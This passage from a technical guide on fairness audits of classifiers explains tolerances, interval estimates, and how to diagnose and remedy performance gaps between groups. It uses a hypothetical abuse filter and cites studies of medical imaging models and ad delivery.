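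The five-point tolerance is the weaker part of the audit. It is large relative to the overall error rate of 6%, because a group with an error rate of 11% could pass. Unnecessary referrals, the errors that delay a patient's treatment, make up only 2.8% of cases, so they could nearly triple in one group without exceeding the limit. The data would have supported a stricter standard, since the intervals for sex and age fit within two points and the one for income fits within three.

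### The table to publish

An audit should publish enough for readers to apply their own tolerance. For each group, it should report the size, the number of positives, both scores, the signed gap and its interval, the tolerance and the verdict. It should also explain the tolerance in terms of errors per 1,000, and state any floor and the size of the chance gap.

For the filter, the tolerances of 0.05 for the true positive rate and 0.025 for the false positive rate come from the platform's limits on harm. The 0.05 tolerance for AUC and weighted F1 is a convention that permits more harm than those limits, so a pass on either metric is weaker evidence that the spread is tolerable. The weighted F1 scores use a common prevalence of 18%. The AUC for the rest, in each comparison, assumes that the filter's scores are at the same level in all three groups. The intervals are normal approximations, which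 are rough for group C.

| Group | Metric | Group's score | Rest's score | Gap | 90% interval | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4,000 messages, 800 abusive | AUC | 0.90 | 0.89 | +0.01 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.05 | within |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.887 | 0.884 | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 | 0.05 | within |
| | True positive rate | 0.800 | 0.783 | +0.017 | −0.049 to +0.083 | 0.05 | cannot tell |
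| | False positive rate | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.000 | −0.018 to +0.018 | 0.025 | within |
| B: 1,000 messages, 100 abusive | AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.04 to +0.04 | 0.05 | within |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.000 | −0.018 to +0.019 | 0.05 | within |
| | True positive rate | 0.800 | 0.798 | +0.002 | −0.067 to +0.072 | 0.05 | cannot tell |
| | False positive rate | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.000 | −0.019 to +0.019 | 0.025 | within |
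| C: 100 messages, 20 abusive | AUC | 0.84 | 0.90 | −0.06 | −0.16 to +0.04 | 0.05 | cannot tell |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.868 | 0.887 | −0.019 | −0.071 to +0.032 | 0.05 | cannot tell |
| | True positive rate | 0.700 | 0.800 | −0.100 | −0.270 to +0.070 | 0.05 | cannot tell |
| | False positive rate | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.000 | −0.056 to +0.056 | 0.025 | cannot tell |

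## Finding out where a gap comes from

Suppose the auditors label another 400 messages from group C and the filter performs exactly as before. It has now found 70 of the group's 100 abusive messages, and its AUC for the group is still 0.84. Both figures are more than two standard errors below those for everyone else, so chance is no longer a likely explanation. The filter may rank the group's messages badly, or the shared threshold may sit at the wrong point for their scores. The messages may also be harder to classify, or the people who labelled them may have made mistakes. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the auditors check them in turn:

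1. Compute the gap separately for each source of data, such as each hospital or each kind of message.
2. Within each source, compare the AUC gap with the gaps in the true and false positive rates, to separate poor ranking from a badly placed threshold.
3. If the threshold seems to be at fault, check whether the same score goes with the same share of positive cases in every group.
4. Compare the group with similar cases from the rest, such as patients of the same age.
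5. Ask other reviewers to relabel a random sample of cases from every group without seeing the scores.

The first four checks use data the auditors already have. Relabelling comes last because it is expensive, but auditors who have reason to distrust the labels should start with it, since wrong labels would distort the other checks too.

### Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold

In the shifted-scores example, one group had more false positives and fewer missed cases than the other at the same AUC. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes this pattern of errors in a model that reads chest X-rays. In groups where the model more often called sick patients healthy, it less often called healthy patients sick.

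Only Group C's true positive rate differs from the rest's, so the group doesn't fit this pattern. Lowering its threshold would catch more abuse but also wrongly flag more messages. Its lower AUC also suggests that the classifier ranks its messages poorly.

If the threshold does turn out to be the problem, the next question is whether the scores mean the same thing in each group. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, derive the best threshold from the consequences of errors:

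best threshold = harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + benefit of a true positive)

If four wrong flags are as bad as one missed abusive message, the best threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, so the filter should flag any message with at least a 20% chance of being abusive. The same threshold is best for every group whose scores are accurate probabilities. Error rates may still differ between such groups because their messages differ in how likely they are to be abusive. Moving one group's threshold to equalise the rates would then make decisions worse for that group under the same four-to-one weighting.

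If the scores are inaccurate for one group, the shared threshold treats its members differently from other people with the same risk. In the shifted example, with 20% positives in both groups, a case exactly at the threshold has a 20% chance of being positive in group 1 but only 4% in group 2. Recalibration fixes this by adjusting the group's scores to match observed frequencies.

### Gaps in 133 medical imaging classifiers

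*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) separated ranking effects from threshold effects in 133 classifiers, using more than 700,000 images from ten public datasets. Of the classifiers, 117 classified chest X-rays for one of 13 findings, and the other 16 classified photographs of the skin or retina. Each combined an existing image-analysis network with a simple statistical model and used one threshold for all groups, chosen to find 80% of the positive cases in a separate sample.

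They measured each gap as a spread and tested it with the recentred bootstrap, resampling patients rather than images. They could compare race groups on X-rays from two hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford.

| Test data | Significant AUC gaps (of 117) | Median AUC gap | AUC gap needed for significance | Significant false positive rate gaps (of 117) | Median false positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
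| Both hospitals pooled | 40 | 0.059 | – | 117 | 0.210 |
| Boston | 0 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 107 | 0.118 |
| Stanford | 0 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 54 | 0.059 |

In Boston, the median classifier wrongly flagged 12 more images per 100 in one race group than in another. The researchers attribute the 40 AUC gaps in the pooled data to the two hospitals' different mixes of race groups, which can make a difference between hospitals look like a gap between groups. The larger pooled sample probably isn't the whole reason, because a test on the average of the two hospitals' gaps used the same patients and found no significant AUC gap. The researchers recommend reporting results for each hospital separately.

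The error rates looked like a threshold effect, at least in Boston. Among patients under 40 there, the median classifier wrongly flagged 13% of images without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients. It detected 50% of true findings in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in white patients. In 60 classifiers, the same race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate, compared with about 29 expected if the groups' rankings on the two rates were unrelated. The evidence from Stanford was weaker, with 48 such classifiers compared with 39 expected.

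Some of these AUC gaps may still be real. The median gap in Boston, 0.060, was larger than a typical tolerance of 0.05 but smaller than the 0.082 needed for significance. To test how well their method detects a real difference, the researchers shuffled race among the patients and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. When the noise produced a median AUC gap of 0.042, only 25% of tests were significant, and when it produced a gap of 0.078, 64% were. They acknowledge that the tests could miss real differences and call for equivalence tests on larger samples. The 117 classifiers also share the same patients, so they aren't 117 independent confirmations.

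Shuffling race also showed the effect of counting images instead of patients. Any gap that remains after shuffling is due to chance, so about 5% of tests should come out significant. For the false positive rate, drawing patients found a significant gap in 5.2% of tests, but treating every image as independent found one in 52%. For AUC, the figures were 6.2% and 13.3%. The correlation between one patient's images therefore matters more for false positive rates than for AUC.

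Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed nine published studies of medical classifiers. Only one of 34 AUC gaps was significant, and none remained significant with a more cautious estimate of the variance. In contrast, 36 of 49 gaps in the true or false positive rate were significant. They had to work from published counts of images, but 16 of the 21 gaps in chest X-ray studies remained significant after they adjusted for repeated images.

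### Age, insurance and other differences between the cases

Lotfinia and colleagues found that AUC differed significantly by age within hospitals in 64 of the 117 chest X-ray classifiers. Changing the threshold can't remove an AUC gap. AUC also differed by type of insurance in 59 classifiers, but insurance is closely related to age. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the images from people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and 32% of the images from people with private insurance. When the researchers compared insurance groups within age bands, no AUC gap was significant, and the number of significant false positive rate gaps fell from 116 to 18.

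Narrower comparisons also reduce the sample. When the researchers separated the data by hospital, the average AUC gap by race had to reach 0.066 to be significant. When they also separated it by X-ray view and age band, the gap had to reach 0.143. A gap that is no longer significant after several such divisions may still exist but be too hard to detect.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even a perfect model can be expected to perform unequally when groups differ in the real world. Their ideal model gives the exact probability that a case is positive, given its inputs. Suppose every message in one group has a 5% or 95% chance of being abusive, and every message in another has a 40% or 60% chance. With a threshold of 0.5, the ideal model labels 95% of the first group's messages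 correctly and 60% of the second's. Equal accuracy would suggest that the model was doing worse than it could on the first group.

The paper sets out four simple ways groups can differ, and whether holding one variable fixed removes the gap for a model that doesn't use group membership.

| Difference between groups | Example for the abuse filter | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs differ, but the same input means the same risk (covariate shift) | one group sends more private messages, which are harder to classify | the inputs |
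| Prevalence differs, but positive cases look alike, and so do negative ones (label shift) | group B sends half as much abuse as group A | the true class |
| The same input means a different risk (outcome shift) | a phrase is an insult in one group and a joke in another | neither is enough |
| Prevalence is the same, but positive or negative cases look different (presentation shift) | one group's abuse uses different slang | neither is enough |

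Groups A and B are an example of label shift. Their accuracy and F1 differ, but their true and false positive rates, which hold the true class fixed, are the same. In the last two cases, a good model needs to use group membership, and even then it will usually perform unequally across groups.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a reweighting method to separate the mix of cases from other causes:

1. Choose a feature that might explain the gap.
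2. Give each case in the whole test set a weight proportional to the probability that a case with this feature comes from the group.
3. Compute the metric with these weights. The result is the classifier's performance on a population with the group's mix of cases.
4. Subtract this result from the group's own score. What remains is a gap that the mix can't explain.

Suppose the auditors find that the filter works much better on public posts than on private messages.

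| Abusive messages found | Group C | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 45 of 50 (90%) | 608 of 675 (90%) |
| Private messages | 25 of 50 (50%) | 112 of 225 (50%) |
| All | 70 of 100 (70%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |

The filter finds the same share of each kind of abuse in group C as in the other groups, but half of group C's abuse is in private messages, compared with a quarter elsewhere. If the other groups had group C's mix, their true positive rate would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70, and the gap of 0.10 would fall to zero. The 90% interval for the adjusted gap is about ±0.07, so group C's true positive rate could still be lower by more than the tolerance of 0.05.

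Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The inputs explained more of the gaps for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, so the relationship between the other inputs and enrolment probably differed between groups.

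The method has two serious limits. First, it can't tell a difficult mix of cases from a model that handles some cases badly for no good reason. If the inputs mean the same thing in every group, even a poor model that doesn't use group membership will show no gap after reweighting. Second, the test cases may not represent the people the classifier will judge. If the filter's test data contained only messages that somebody had reported, and group C reported less abuse, neither the plain comparison nor the adjusted one would be reliable without an assumption about who reports what.

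### Mistakes in the labels

A classifier can appear to fail a group because the labels are wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied programs that outline objects in images and simulated biased outlines for one group. One program's accuracy differed between groups by 0.120 when the researchers scored it against the biased outlines, but by 0.006 when they scored it against the true ones.

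Suppose reviewers who know group C's language find that 12 of the 30 messages labeled abusive that the filter missed were friendly banter. With those labels corrected, the filter found 70 of 88 abusive messages, or about 80%, and the gap disappears.

Wrong labels can also hide a gap. Suppose instead that the first reviewers overlooked 40 abusive messages that the filter also passed. The filter's true positive rate would then be 70 out of 140, or 50%. The auditors therefore need to relabel messages marked acceptable as well as those marked abusive. They also need to relabel some messages from the rest, or they will correct only one side of the comparison.

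Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, reported that classifiers wrongly called sick patients healthy more often in some under-served groups. In the reanalysis by Lotfinia and colleagues, this error rate differed by 0.122 between groups defined by race and sex in the Boston data, far more than the 0.017 expected by chance. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, questioned the cause of the gap. They argued that the gap alone couldn't show that the algorithms were biased, because the data might be.

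According to The Pathologist, a magazine for laboratory doctors, the original researchers accepted several of the criticisms, including those about differences in prevalence and using software to read labels from medical reports. They still insisted that the biases were in the datasets and that developers must deal with them before hospitals use the software.

### People bear the gap whatever its cause

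The original researchers' reply has merit because a patient whom the software wrongly calls healthy may go untreated, whether the cause is the algorithm, the labels or the mix of patients. The cause affects the choice of remedy, but the filter in the private messages example misses 30% of group C's abuse whatever the cause.

An adjustment can also explain away a gap that the developers caused. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* describes two errors in studies of discrimination. Researchers who leave out a relevant factor may mistake an ordinary difference for discrimination, while controlling for every available factor may hide discrimination that works through one of them.

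If the table of group C's messages listed "messages in group C's slang" instead of "private messages", the arithmetic would be the same and the adjusted gap would still be zero. But the filter may find only half of the abuse in slang because its developers collected too few examples of it. The adjustment would then hide the failure that the auditors were looking for.

A reasonable rule is to adjust only for features that would make a case hard for anyone, such as blur in an X-ray. To test a feature, auditors can ask skilled people to classify the same cases. If moderators who speak group C's language find 90% of the abuse in slang, those messages aren't inherently difficult. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* proposes another approach for decisions with a clear and measurable purpose. Researchers use all the available information to estimate each person's risk,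 then adjust for that risk alone. With either method, auditors should publish the unadjusted gap next to the adjusted one.

### Matching the response to the cause

| What the checks found | Response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| scores run too high or too low for one group | recalibrate the scores or use separate thresholds | may be unlawful |
| scores differ between sites | set a threshold for each site | needs enough cases from each site |
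| the classifier ranks one group's cases worse | collect better data and retrain | may help some groups and harm others |
| one group has more cases that are hard for anyone | add information or human review | costs money, and the gap may remain |
| labels are wrong | relabel, retrain and repeat the audit | needs reviewers who know the group |
| no remedy is ready in time | restrict the use of the classifier or don't deploy it | people lose whatever benefit it gave them |

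**Separate thresholds** are the easiest response because they require no retraining, but they may be illegal if they depend on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps a single threshold for everyone because, in many closely regulated fields, separate ones would be unlawful disparate treatment (treating people differently because of such a characteristic).

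A single threshold may carry a legal risk too. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a policy brief from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that US law also recognises disparate impact, which concerns hidden barriers to equal opportunity and doesn't require intent to discriminate. An operator could face one kind of claim for using separate thresholds and a disparate impact claim for keeping a shared one that produces unequal results.

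One way to reduce this tension is to base the threshold on the technical cause. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, without using race. They suggest that developers examine thresholds before retraining a model, but didn't test any threshold changes.

Collecting more data is a common recommendation. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that unrepresentative data made up 38% of the instances of bias described in the studies it reviewed, and label problems 19%. These percentages show how often researchers mention each cause, not how much of a gap it produces.

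Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the recommendation on intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but reduced it for patients in the "other" category. Neither a larger share of a group in the training data nor a closer match between the hospitals reliably predicted an improvement. Some of this variation may be noise because a few groups were very small. For example, a test set of 400 at one hospital would contain about seven Black patients.

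A better predictor was the difference between the share of a group that the model labelled positive and the share that was actually positive. Accuracy can't exceed one minus this difference, so a model that labels 30% of a group positive when the true share is 10% is right at most 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing data that reduces the difference and then recalibrating the scores. With the best choice of data, recalibration increased the average gain in accuracy from 6.1 to 8.7 percentage points for the "other" group, but reduced it from 4.2 to 3.4 for Black patients.

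They also conclude that the combination gives better results in the worst case, but their figures support this only for white patients. With the worst choice of data, the average loss for the "other" group grew from 3.4 to 13.0 points when they recalibrated. Developers should therefore test each new dataset on every group before adopting it.

Balancing the training data doesn't fix a threshold problem either. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some of their image-analysis networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each race category. The median gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 0.096 for classifiers built on these networks and 0.092 for those built on public networks. It was 0.093 for those built on an untrained network with random settings.

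Retraining can help a group without narrowing the gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained networks on X-rays together with the doctors' written reports, overall AUC rose by a median of 0.043 compared with training on the images alone. The lowest AUC among race groups rose significantly in 36 of 52 comparisons, but the AUC gap between race groups didn't change significantly in any of them. An auditor who tracked only the gap would have missed these improvements.

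### When forcing parity makes things worse

Developers can also train a model to minimise the gap itself, or adjust its decisions until the groups' error rates match. The main objection is that the easiest way to close a gap may be to serve the better-off groups worse, which critics call levelling down. For example, the operator could equalise true positive rates by raising the threshold for groups A and B until the filter found only 70% of their abuse. This would let through 90 more abusive messages without improving detection for group C.

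Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured this effect on four prediction tasks with US census data. One method set separate thresholds for each group to equalize both true and false positive rates. It reduced both overall accuracy and the lowest accuracy of any combination of race and sex by 13.3 percentage points. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall, and the lowest balanced accuracy of any combination fell by 3.2 points.

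The reason is that every group must be able to reach the same error rates, so performance for the other groups has to drop to match the group whose cases the classifier ranks worst. Because the filter ranks group C's messages worse, its operator could match both rates only by making the filter worse for everyone else, for instance by ignoring some of its flags at random. Tomar's results are a reason not to match both rates regardless of the accuracy lost, but they don't rule out every use of separate thresholds. This method kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of the cases where it narrowed a gap, so a simple limit on lost accuracy would have ruled out nearly all the harmful versions.

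Pfohl, Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training when they built models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which doctors use to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. Some versions penalised differences between groups, and others were trained to improve results for the worst-served group. These versions typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training combined with good calibration and a well-chosen threshold. This result assumes that recorded outcomes are equally accurate for all groups and that nothing limits the number of people who can receive treatment.

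If treatment is scarce, a place taken from one person can go to another, so equalising error rates may help the worse-off group. The objection is strongest when one group's loss does not benefit the other, as can happen in online advertising. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that had to show important advertisements, such as job offers, equally to men and women. When competition made it expensive to reach women, the platform's best response was to show fewer of these advertisements to men without showing more to women. A rule that the total number shown must not fall prevented this.

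*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar effect with real advertisements. A change Meta made to its system to comply with a legal settlement reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, recommend reporting the net benefit to each group, and regard a model as fairer if it gives more help to groups with worse health. A simpler way for auditors to guard against levelling down is to compare each group's results before and after the change, and to count a narrower gap as an improvement only if at least one group is better off.

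### When the operator can't fix the classifier

Some organisations buy a classifier and can't retrain it or see how it works. *Fairness Theatre* examines this situation with 168,550 student records from a Canadian college, where software predicts which students will finish their courses so that advisers can help the others. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues tried six ways of adjusting the predictions without changing the model. These moved errors between groups but didn't consistently reduce the gaps. Two of the adjustments favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

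If no adjustment works, the operator has to decide whether to use the classifier for the group it serves badly. The natural test is to compare the filter with the floor of 60%, the share of abuse in group C's language that moderators find on their own. With the extra messages, the filter's 70% has an interval of 60% to 78%, so turning it off for group C would probably let more abuse through. The operator could keep it running while the developers collect more examples of the group's messages. If moderators could find 85%, it would be better to send them all of group C's messages and use the filter only for everyone else.
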